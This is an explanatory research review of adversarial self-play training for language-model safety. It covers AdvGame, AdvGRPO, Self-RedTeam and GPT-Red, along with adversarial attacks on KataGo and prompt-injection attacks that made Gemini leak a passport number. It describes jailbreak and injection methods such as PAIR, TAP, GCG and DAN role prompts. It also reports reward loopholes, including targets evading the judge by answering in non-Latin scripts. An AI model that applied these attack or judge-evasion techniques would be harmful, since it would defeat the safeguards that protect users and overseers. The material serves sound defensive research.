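AdvGame avoids this by reversing both players' goals between harmful and harmless seeds. On a harmful seed, the target should steer the user towards safe information, and the attacker is rewarded when the target complies. On a harmless seed, the target should comply, and the attacker is rewarded when the target avoids the request. The attacker therefore has to make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful. Gibberish does neither, so both players can do badly in the same round, which is impossible in a zero-sum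 game.

The judge in AdvGame compares replies instead of scoring them individually. For every seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and a check rejects any that changed the seed's meaning. The target writes two replies to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The judge then chooses between the two prompts by comparing the better reply to each, so an attack has to work against the target's better reply. The update makes the winning prompts and replies more likely relative to the losing ones.

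These training details greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, 8.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded after the full training, compared with 30.8% when the judge scored each reply separately. The full method also generates prompts and replies with a moving average of recent versions of each model. Using only the newest versions raised the success rate to 49.5%, perhaps because training then fitted the models too closely to their latest changes.

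AdvGame includes no comparison that changes only the reward rule. The closest is a version of AdvGame that uses separate scores and the same general kind of update as Self-RedTeam, but keeps the two models and the swapped rewards. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against this version, compared with 41.1% against Self-RedTeam. Using two models and swapping the rewards may well have helped, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

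AdvGame has a unique equilibrium because both players' objectives include a KL penalty for moving away from their original models. Like the best attacker under such a penalty, the best target multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales, so every reply the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability.

Suppose the original target complies with a harmful prompt 99.9% of the time, and refusing earns 1 point more than complying. At β = 0.1, the best target would still comply about 4% of the time. The calculation also assumes the target is told whether the original seed was harmful, while a real target has to infer this from the disguised prompt.

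AdvGame's target held up fairly well against attack methods not used in its training. PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to revise an attack after each reply, succeeded on 45% and 49% of their goals against the original Qwen2.5-7B, and on 7% and 10% against the trained target. The success rate of GCG, which uses the target's parameters to search for strings that are often unreadable, fell from 62% to 25%. This smaller improvement is unsurprising because AdvGame trains only against readable attacks.

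Training made Llama 3.1 8B safer, but it also reduced the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that the model answered from 99% to 70%. The AdvGame paper suggests that the Llama attacker was too weak to produce enough harmless prompts that provoked refusals, so the target got little practice in answering them.

### How AdvGRPO keeps the attacker in the game

AdvGRPO is the joint method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. It uses GRPO, the update rule that compares each output with others for the same request. AdvGame's researchers had found this kind of training unstable. AdvGRPO adds three measures intended to make joint training work better.

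One method alternates between the two models, training one for ten steps while the other stays fixed. It also trains the attacker alone before joint training begins. If both models start untrained, the target soon wins almost every round, because rejecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. When every attack in a group gets the same score, the attacker can't learn which was better, and the target learns nothing from them either.

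The third measure is to rescale different rewards separately before combining them. The attacker gets one score for how well the target's reply served the harmful goal and another for the quality of the prompt. If the first score ranged from 0 to 1 within a group of attacks and the second only from 0.70 to 0.74, differences in prompt quality would have little effect on a simple sum. AdvGRPO therefore gives both scores the same spread within the group before combining them, so each score's influence depends on its chosen weight.

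On harmful goals, the target's reward is 1 minus the attack score, which is calculated as

$$\text{attack score}=\frac{\text{relevance}\times(\text{harm}+\text{detail})}{200}$$

GPT-4.1 rates each reply's relevance, harm and detail from 0 to 10. An irrelevant reply or a plain refusal scores 0, and a relevant, detailed and very harmful one scores 1. But a relevant, detailed and harmless reply scores 0.5, which halves the target's reward. The formula therefore favours refusing over giving a detailed, safe answer on the same subject.

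Harmless requests make up the other half of the target's training, and GPT-4.1 scores the replies for relevance and detail. The attacker plays no role in this half, and the target sees the requests in plain form. It therefore gets no practice with harmless requests disguised as attacks, unlike the targets in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame.

The researchers tested each measure by removing or weakening it and then training three times, each with a different random seed. The table gives the average percentage of benchmark attacks that succeeded and the standard deviation across the three runs.

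| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Rewards added without separate rescaling | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Switching after every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| No earlier training for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

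The full method had the lowest average, or tied for it, on every benchmark. Its researchers conclude that separate rescaling and the pre-trained attacker matter most. The averages support this, but three runs are too few to be sure. On WildJailbreak, leaving out the attacker's earlier training raised the rate by about 10 percentage points, which is about one standard error of the difference. The clearer result may be that runs without these measures varied more.

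None of the measures kept the attacks varied. The attacker usually presented its requests as part of a thriller or crime novel and changed mainly the wording. In runs that trained only the attacker, the researchers tried two remedies that act on individual word choices rather than strategy. A bonus for randomness in the first few words raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the attack success rate from 84% to 73%. A method that kept the randomness steady changed neither figure much.

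In Self-RedTeam, the attacker trained through self-play produced more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed target. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 strategies. The attacker trained against a fixed target used one strategy in 86% of its attacks, while no strategy appeared in more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks. Joint training may therefore preserve variety in some set-ups, although it did not in AdvGRPO or in Tava's runs. One possible reason is that Self-RedTeam does not compare several attacks on the same request, but nobody has tested this.

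### Comparing the three systems

*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares the three systems on Qwen2.5-7B, but takes its results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper, which used a different judging set-up. The table therefore includes the unmodified model's results from both papers. HarmBench and WildGuardTest contain attacks that other researchers prepared, and DAN prompts tell the model to act as a character without rules. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

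| Target | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | WildGuardTest attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Figures from the AdvGame paper** | | | | | | |
| Unmodified | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
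| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| **Figures from the AdvGRPO paper's own tests** | | | | | | |
| Unmodified | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The AdvGRPO paper copies Self-RedTeam's DAN figure as 36.6%, but the original is 36.3%.

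The same unmodified model answered 82.4% of XSTest's questions in one paper and 95.6% in the other. AdvGRPO's apparent lead over AdvGame on this benchmark therefore comes almost entirely from differences in how the two papers ran the test. AdvGame lost 1.2 percentage points from its starting score, and the two AdvGRPO targets lost 0 and 2.0 points from theirs.

AdvGame's safety advantage looks more solid. It reduced successful WildJailbreak attacks by 88% from its own starting point, compared with 75% for the better AdvGRPO target and 41% for Self-RedTeam. On DAN, the reductions were 72%, 39% and zero, respectively. The AdvGRPO paper suggests that its attacker's narrow range of strategies may explain the weak result on DAN.

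In the AdvGame paper's tests, no DAN attacks succeeded against Self-RedTeam, but that result depends on how the tests were run. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the share of DAN attacks that succeeded fell from 39% to 22%. The AdvGame paper used GPT-4o as the judge and asked it whether responses were harmful instead of whether the model refused, which may explain some of the difference.

AdvGRPO's target was safer after training against the larger attacker, but it also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which resemble attacks. The target may have learned to treat an elaborate fictional setting as a reason to refuse. The evidence is thin because each result comes from a single training run.

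### What a changing attacker adds

All three systems combine joint training with other changes, such as new training data and rewards for answering harmless requests. A fairer test of the game itself is to train the same target the same way but without an attacker that keeps improving.

AdvGame did this with an attacker that learned only to format its output correctly. Liu and colleagues instead trained a target on ready-made prompts. Their targets in the table also received the extra examples of ordinary answers. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, and each paper used its own tests.

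| Benchmark | AdvGame: unmodified | AdvGame: fixed attacker | AdvGame: joint training | Self-RedTeam: unmodified | Self-RedTeam: ready-made prompts | Self-RedTeam: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 39.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 |

In AdvGame, training the target against a fixed attacker accounted for 87% of the improvement on WildJailbreak and almost all of it on HarmBench. Training the attacker as well halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak. In Self-RedTeam, self-play helped on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks.

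Self-play helped more without the examples of ordinary answers. WildJailbreak's attacks then succeeded 32% of the time after self-play, compared with 59% after training on ready-made prompts. With the examples included, self-play also helped the larger Qwen2.5-14B more than the 7B model. Attacks on the 14B model succeeded 37% of the time after self-play, compared with 51% after training on ready-made prompts. But self-play added newly written attacks to the ready-made prompts, which gave the target 50% more training samples. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra data, and measuring how much would require a comparison with equal numbers of samples.

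## When attacker and target adapt only to each other

A target trained jointly with an attacker may learn to resist that attacker but few others. In *harmful co-adaptation*, the training attacker's success rate falls without a matching fall for held-out attackers, which played no part in the training. For example, if the training attacker's success rate drops from 60% to 5% but a held-out attacker's drops only from 60% to 50%, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the training attacker. Co-adaptation can also be harmless. AdvGame's target became much harder to attack with PAIR and TAP, which it had never faced in training.

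Harmful co-adaptation can take five forms. Attacker and target may keep countering each other in a cycle, or the target may forget how to resist old attacks. One side may overpower the other, so learning stops. The attacker may settle on a narrow set of attacks, which leaves the target untested on everything else. The two may also tacitly cooperate, for example by both benefiting from the same mistake by the judge. Researchers have seen narrowing and overpowering when training language models this way. The case for the other three is still mostly theoretical.

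### Two games that never settle

Suppose a target can guard against attacks of style A or style B, but not both. The table shows how often an attempt succeeds.

| | Attacker uses style A | Attacker uses style B |
|---|---|---|
| Target guards against A | 10% | 90% |
| Target guards against B | 90% | 10% |

If the target guards against style A, the attacker's best response is style B, which works 90% of the time. The target's best response is to guard against B, which cuts B's success rate to 10%. The attacker then returns to A, and the target returns to guarding against A. This cycle repeats forever because the target forgets how to guard against one style whenever it learns to guard against the other.

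The only equilibrium is an even mix. If the target guards against A with probability *p*, style A succeeds at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8*p* and style B at 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Both rates are 50% at *p* = ½. At any other value of *p*, one of the styles works more than half the time.

A language model may be able to maintain defenses against both styles of attack at once, which would end the cycle. Cycling is more plausible where the defenses conflict, for example if resisting both styles meant refusing too many harmless requests.

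Some training methods alternate in much the same way. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes the attacker while training the target towards a best response, then trains the attacker against the updated target. Each update usually stops well short of a full best response, but training with small updates can also fail to converge.

In a second game, the target controls a number *x* and the attacker a number *y*. The attacker wants *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* to be large, and the target wants it to be small. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. At each step, both move at the same time in the direction that improves their own score, with step size η:

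$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the terms in *xy*:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as they were at the start. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

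If the players take turns, the spiral stops growing, but they keep circling the equilibrium. A penalty for moving away from a reference point can make them converge. If each step also pulls both numbers towards zero with a strength of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per step. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all have such a penalty, which may help explain why cycling is hard to find in their results. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes an AdvGRPO run in which both models' rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps and then levelled off. But a KL penalty pulls the models towards their starting points, which may be far from the equilibrium of the original game.

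### Exploitability, and why training curves miss it

A target's *exploitability* is how much a fresh attacker could gain by playing a best response to it, compared with the result at equilibrium. If *S*(*a*, θ) is the success rate of attacker *a* against target θ, and *v* is the success rate at equilibrium, then

$$\text{Exploitability}(\theta)=\max_a S(a,\theta)-v$$

In the guarding game, a target that always guards against A has an exploitability of 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points, while the even mix has an exploitability of zero.

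A training curve plots only the current attacker's success rate. Just after the target has learned to guard against A, the curve shows 10%, although a fresh attacker could reach 90%. A flat curve can also mislead. In the second game, suppose *y* can range only from −1 to 1. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the score is 0, as it is at equilibrium, but the attacker could raise it to 1 by moving to *y* = 1. If the attacker has stopped improving for some unrelated reason, the curve stays flat even though the target still has this weakness.

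For a language model, nobody knows *v* or can compute the maximum. A developer can freeze the target, train a new attacker against it, and compare the new attacker's results with those of the attacker from the training loop.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a policy for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The policy scored 240 when it played with a copy of itself, as it had in training, but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method was designed to prevent that partner from lowering the score by simply sabotaging the game.

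### Lopsided contests and tacit cooperation

When one side overpowers the other, learning stops because attacks on the same request all get the same score. AdvGRPO trains its attacker in advance to avoid this. In Tava's three joint runs, only 39% of the groups of attacks provided any learning signal at first.

In those runs, the attackers' success rate against the current target rose from about 4% of attempts in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three. The schedule probably favoured the attackers, because in each round the target took about 12 small training steps while the attacker could take up to 128. Although the runs narrowed, they did not meet the definition of harmful co-adaptation, because the rising success rate gave no false impression of safety.

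The narrowing also took time to appear. In two of the three runs, the attacks first became more varied, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times their original spread within two updates. The spread took 10 to 12 updates to fall below three-quarters of its starting value, so a developer who checked diversity only early in training would have missed the narrowing.

Tacit cooperation is harder to establish. When two models' rewards are exact opposites, any mistake by the judge that helps one hurts the other equally. Both can benefit from the same mistake only if their rewards are not exact opposites. One conjectured example is that in AdvGame, a reply to a harmful request could reward both models if the judge classified it as compliance when scoring the attacker and as safe information when scoring the target.

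One-sided loopholes, by contrast, have appeared in practice. In multi-turn training, AdvGRPO's attackers often answered the harmful request themselves, so the researchers gave such prompts no credit for quality. They also gave the target no reward when it answered an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which could have been an easy way to evade the judge.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that training one model as both attacker and target can mix up their objectives and encourage useless play, such as an attacker that refuses to attack. Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker did refuse a quarter of its tasks. But Self-RedTeam updates each role on its own reward, so the attacker gains nothing from making the target's job easier. Liu and colleagues also found it critical to normalise the rewards separately for each role. The refusals look more like behaviour carried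 over from the target role than like cooperation.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The most thorough test of repeated adversarial training comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that nevertheless beat it in 97% of games. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The same attacker loses to human amateurs.

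In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this *cyclic attack*. They trained each attacker on games against a frozen copy of the target. The attacker could query the target's network for the moves it would make but had no access to its parameters.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of the defences, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers that beat them. One of them used an entirely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

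Their second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the target until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped rising, then trained the attacker against the new target. Only 18% of the target's training games were against the attacker. The rest were against itself, to preserve its general skill.

With a moderate amount of search (the number of positions the program examines before each move), each target soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the final target often lost to the ninth attacker, which had trained against it, and to two new attackers from outside the loop. One of the new attackers started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use the cyclic attack. It still learned a cyclic attack, even though it never played any of the intermediate targets.

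For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often attackers beat each target. The last column compares the computation used to train attacker and target.

| Target | Search per move | Attacker | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the target's |
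|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original cyclic attacker | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Two-stone trick | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth attacker | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth attacker | 42% | 26% |
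| After nine rounds | 512 | New, from the early version | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | New, from the original attacker | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 78% | 467% |

The loop did make the target harder to beat when the target searched more. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and the other one also failed at high search. But the target lost some of its ordinary strength. At 4,096 positions per move, the undefended 2022 network beat the final target in 66% of games.

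The loop showed little sign of cycling or forgetting. The final target beat all the earlier attackers, and the ninth attacker beat all the earlier targets. Tseng and colleagues credit the targets' memory to a store of training games large enough to include every previous round. Every attacker in the loop used a cyclic attack, but the attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human amateur can defend against all of these variants by capturing the stones inside the ring in time, whereas the target learned to handle each variant it met without learning this general defence.

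The loop also showed that an attacker's low success rate doesn't always mean its target has become safer. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets, but the ninth attacker, which had trained for longer, beat those same targets. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had got stuck.

The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness. Even the original attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer searching 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only opponents that reason as it does may never have to judge such positions correctly.

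### Go since 2024, and what carries over to language models

These win rates are for networks from 2024 and earlier. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) interleaved convolutional and transformer layers and reported that this lowered the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games from the original attacker. Recorded games cannot adapt to a new network, so the result is weaker evidence than a win rate against a newly trained attacker would be.

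KataGo's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, after all of these experiments were done. The weakness may well persist in current programs. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who had lost to AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing foolish, messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported the remark, which is a player's opinion, not an experimental result.

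Building a robust system should be easier in Go than in language in several ways. The rules determine who won, so the outcome is never misjudged. An attacker can choose only among legal moves. A Go program also has no equivalent of over-refusal, because the game doesn't force a trade-off between playing well and being hard to exploit.

The language models targeted in SEAS and Rainbow Teaming also resisted earlier attacks far better than new ones. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that leading defences against prompt injection remained vulnerable to attackers trained specifically against them.

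The Go numbers also may not apply directly to language models. A Go program has to move every turn and can lose the game by misjudging one group of stones, while a language model can refuse a request and its developer can add filters around it. Language models are first trained on human writing rather than games against themselves, so they may not share KataGo's weakness if self-play caused it. Most outsiders also have less access to a commercial model than these attackers had to KataGo's network.

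AdvGame's results against PAIR and TAP are more encouraging than anything in the Go experiments, but PAIR and TAP are a milder test because, unlike Tseng and colleagues, they don't train a new attacker against the finished target.

### Keeping old attackers and training against populations

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep old attackers, or their attacks, in the training data. The Go targets did well against earlier attackers, which suggests that this works, but they remained vulnerable to new variants because the stored attacks were so similar.

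More varied training attacks can help a target resist attackers it has not trained against. *REPLICANT* (2026) hardened malware detectors over 15 rounds, using one of two attackers. The first searched separately for a way to disguise each malicious program. Training against it cut its success rate to 35.6%, but the second attacker, which those detectors had not seen, still succeeded 62.4% of the time. The second attacker learned a general policy for disguising programs and produced more varied examples. Training against it cut its success rate to 9.9% and the first attacker's to 16.3%.

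*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against attacks of one strength did not cope well with much weaker or stronger ones. Picking the strength at random during training gave broader protection, though less than the paper's own method of adjusting the attacks.

Population training goes further by keeping several attackers and several targets. Tseng and colleagues suggest a method called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, as a possible way to discover weaknesses like the cyclic attack and train them away. In an attacker–target setting, it works as follows:

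1. Test every stored attacker against every stored target, and record the success rates in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of this table, which gives a probability for each attacker and each target.
3. Train a new attacker against targets drawn with those probabilities, and a new target against attackers drawn in the same way.
4. Add both to the populations and repeat until neither newcomer does better than the existing mix.

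In the guarding game, suppose the populations start with one attacker that uses style A and one target that guards against A. The best new attacker uses style B, and the best new target then guards against B. With all four in the table, the equilibrium is the even mix, and no newcomer can improve on it. PSRO therefore finds the 50% solution, which simple alternation does not reach.

The solution requires choosing between the two targets at random each time. A single target trained against an even mix of attackers can still end up guarding against A. It then fails 50% of the time in training, which is the equilibrium rate, but a new attacker can beat it 90% of the time. A developer who plans to release one model therefore has to hope that training against a population produces a model that guards against both styles.

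The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Testing ten attackers against ten targets takes 100 pairings, and adding one of each takes another 21. Training the new attacker and target takes more computation than running these pairings. In the Go loop, attack training took 18 times as much computation as defence training, and Tseng and colleagues consider it a priority to find varied attacks with less computation.

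There is little direct evidence for population training in this field. Tseng and colleagues did not test PSRO on Go, but they point to DeepNash, a related equilibrium-seeking method that scaled to Stratego, a board game with a larger game tree than Go's. Among language-model systems, Liu and colleagues cite a prompt-injection defence that used population training, and OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a pool of defenders.

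### Training a fresh attacker at the end

Whatever the training method, a developer can measure the target's remaining weaknesses by freezing it after training and training new attackers against it. A new attacker that continues from the last one in the loop is more likely to repeat that attacker's methods. In the Go experiments, Tseng and colleagues instead started an attacker from the early, non-cyclic version to encourage more varied attacks, and it found the two-stone trick.

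Testing a defence against one new attacker is not enough. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, tried 432 settings of one attack-training method on six defences. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others. Its full evaluation used 2,328 learned attackers per agent.

With that many attackers, the average success rate understates the danger. Suppose 95 of 100 attackers succeed on 2% of attempts and the other five on 60%. The average is 4.9%, but a real adversary would use one of the five. The study therefore recommends reporting both the highest success rate of any single attacker and the average over a chosen share of the most successful attackers. In this example, the average for the most successful 5% is 60%.

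Such tests take a lot of compute for large models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less because it searches for situations where an agent fails without training an attacker. Results for trained attackers should include the compute used in training, since a win rate of 81% is more worrying when the attacker needed only 5% of the target's training compute.

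A fresh attacker is no longer an independent test once the developer trains the target on its attacks, because the target has then adapted to it. The next measurement requires a new attacker.

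## What production systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run automated attackers against their own AI systems, use the results to improve those systems, and report that newer versions are harder to break. Their customers also need protection from people and programs that had no part in the training, and the companies' figures vary widely in how much evidence they give of that protection. Some measure only the attacker's strength, and others measure how well a target resists the attacker it trained against.

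### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind's May 2025 account of defending Gemini against prompt injection contains an unusually clean test of this question. Shi and colleagues generated injections with four automated methods. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes an injection and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random strings to a plain request and keeps the ones that help. TAP, which AdvGame also used as a test, keeps revising its most promising attempts. Linear Generation has a model write thousands of variations on injections that already work.

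Gemini 2.0 without added defences was easy to attack. In every scenario tested, at least one method found an injection that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to make.

To train Gemini 2.5, Google took successful injections from the other three methods, used Linear Generation to produce more like them, and placed them in varied conversations. To get a good response to each injection, the researchers ran the model with an added warning not to reveal private information and kept only the replies that did what the user had asked and ignored the injection. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning. Some of the training injections abused Gemini's ability to send email, but the team left out any that abused its ability to edit calendar events, to test whether the training would carry over to that tool.

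Gemini 2.5 at first seemed more resistant. The team replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections written against Gemini 2.0, all involving tools absent from the training data. The injections had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then used the attack methods to generate new injections against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best injection from each method extracted a passport number.

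| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training carried over to the calendar for Beam Search and Actor-Critic, but hardly at all for TAP. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its calendar injection, half as many as against the old model. Shi and colleagues write that without the new attacks they would have wrongly believed Gemini 2.5 to be more robust than it is. (The average drop across the six comparisons is 47 percentage points, which their paper calls a 47% reduction.)

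TAP had supplied some of the seeds for the target's training data, yet it succeeded again just by running a new search.

The training may be only part of the explanation. Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the team found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow injected instructions better. This would affect TAP and Actor-Critic, which write ordinary sentences, more than Beam Search.

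In the hardest case, TAP attacks on the calendar task, adding a simple warning about private information to the prompt helped more than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But the warning can also stop a user from sharing private details with someone they trust. All these figures are for the model alone, and Google puts further safeguards around the version it sells.

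A new attack can also fail even though the weakness remains. The team tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 with three attack methods each. Attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as unadapted ones in 16 of the 24 pairings and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker noisy feedback, which makes the weakness harder to find without removing it. The attackers that got stuck in the Go experiments also made their targets look safer than they were. A developer therefore has reason to run both old and new attacks and judge the system by the worse result.

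### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

The gap between replayed and new attacks is common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

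For each defence, the researchers chose the existing kind of attack that looked most promising, adapted it to the defence and gave it a large computing budget. They chose from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the candidate attacks, and human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they had not just fooled the automatic scoring.

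Two defences that only add instructions or markers to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. Four other defences were separate detectors that screen text for injections. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

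Three of the defences, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, are the most relevant here because they train the model on attacks, as Google did. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark of agent tasks, but 96% of the time under the adaptive search. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ, and did the same against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench.

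The 12 failures provide little direct evidence about a system like GPT-Red, in which the attacker and defenders train together. Nasr and colleagues argue that the three defences repeat an old mistake from image classification, where training against weak or precomputed attacks fails as soon as the attacker adapts. In their account, only training that optimises the attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and then only to the kinds of attack used in the loop.

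This reply has a limit, though, because another of the 12, Data Sentinel, also failed. It is a detector fine-tuned with a worst-case objective of the same general form as the one Mądry and colleagues used. A reinforcement-learning attacker got the protected model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. This is more a warning than a refutation, because Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text disrupts a small dummy task. That is much narrower than training an assistant against a strong attacker across many situations.

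The study also measures whether a defence can be beaten, deliberately ignoring the resources an attack needs. By this standard, a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs could break it in a day. A company defending a live service may reasonably value defences that only slow attackers down, because an attacker who has to send thousands of messages is more likely to be noticed.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

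Unlike those three trained defences, OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, was trained by self-play against a varied collection of defender models, with both sides learning at the same time. It works by sending a prompt, watching how the target responds and trying again.

Each training environment has its own threat model, which specifies what GPT-Red controls and what counts as success. Depending on the environment, GPT-Red may control part of a file on the user's computer, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. The threat model limits it to attacks an outsider could plausibly carry out, much as the driving researchers limited their generators to paths another car could take. The threat model also gives the judge a specific event to check for.

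OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for causing a valid failure. It rewards the defenders for resisting the attack and for finishing the task they were given, so a defender that stops working whenever it sees something odd loses part of its reward. This setup is meant to make GPT-Red find stronger and more varied attacks as the defenders improve. But Tava's experiments and AdvGRPO show that a learning opponent doesn't guarantee variety, and OpenAI's announcement gives no measurements of diversity. A varied pool of defenders may help, since an attack that works on only one of them earns less reward.

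By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, the production model. Only GPT-5.6 was learning at this stage, so the process was closer to search followed by repair than to the two-sided game described earlier. The self-play theorem concerns a target in equilibrium with its attacker, so it would not apply to GPT-5.6 even if its other premises held.

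OpenAI had been doing this on a smaller scale for some months, training a series of weaker predecessors to GPT-Red and using them in every production model from GPT-5.3 onwards. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it sells, so people with access to those models don't also get the attacker, a problem the Self-RedTeam paper acknowledges in its own method.

### What the GPT-Red figures measure

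GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally from an earlier public competition on indirect prompt injection. They differ from those in GPT-Red's training, so the result shows that its skill carries over to new scenarios. But the target was GPT-5.1, which came before OpenAI began training its production models against GPT-Red's predecessors, so the result cannot show whether a model trained against GPT-Red resists other attackers.

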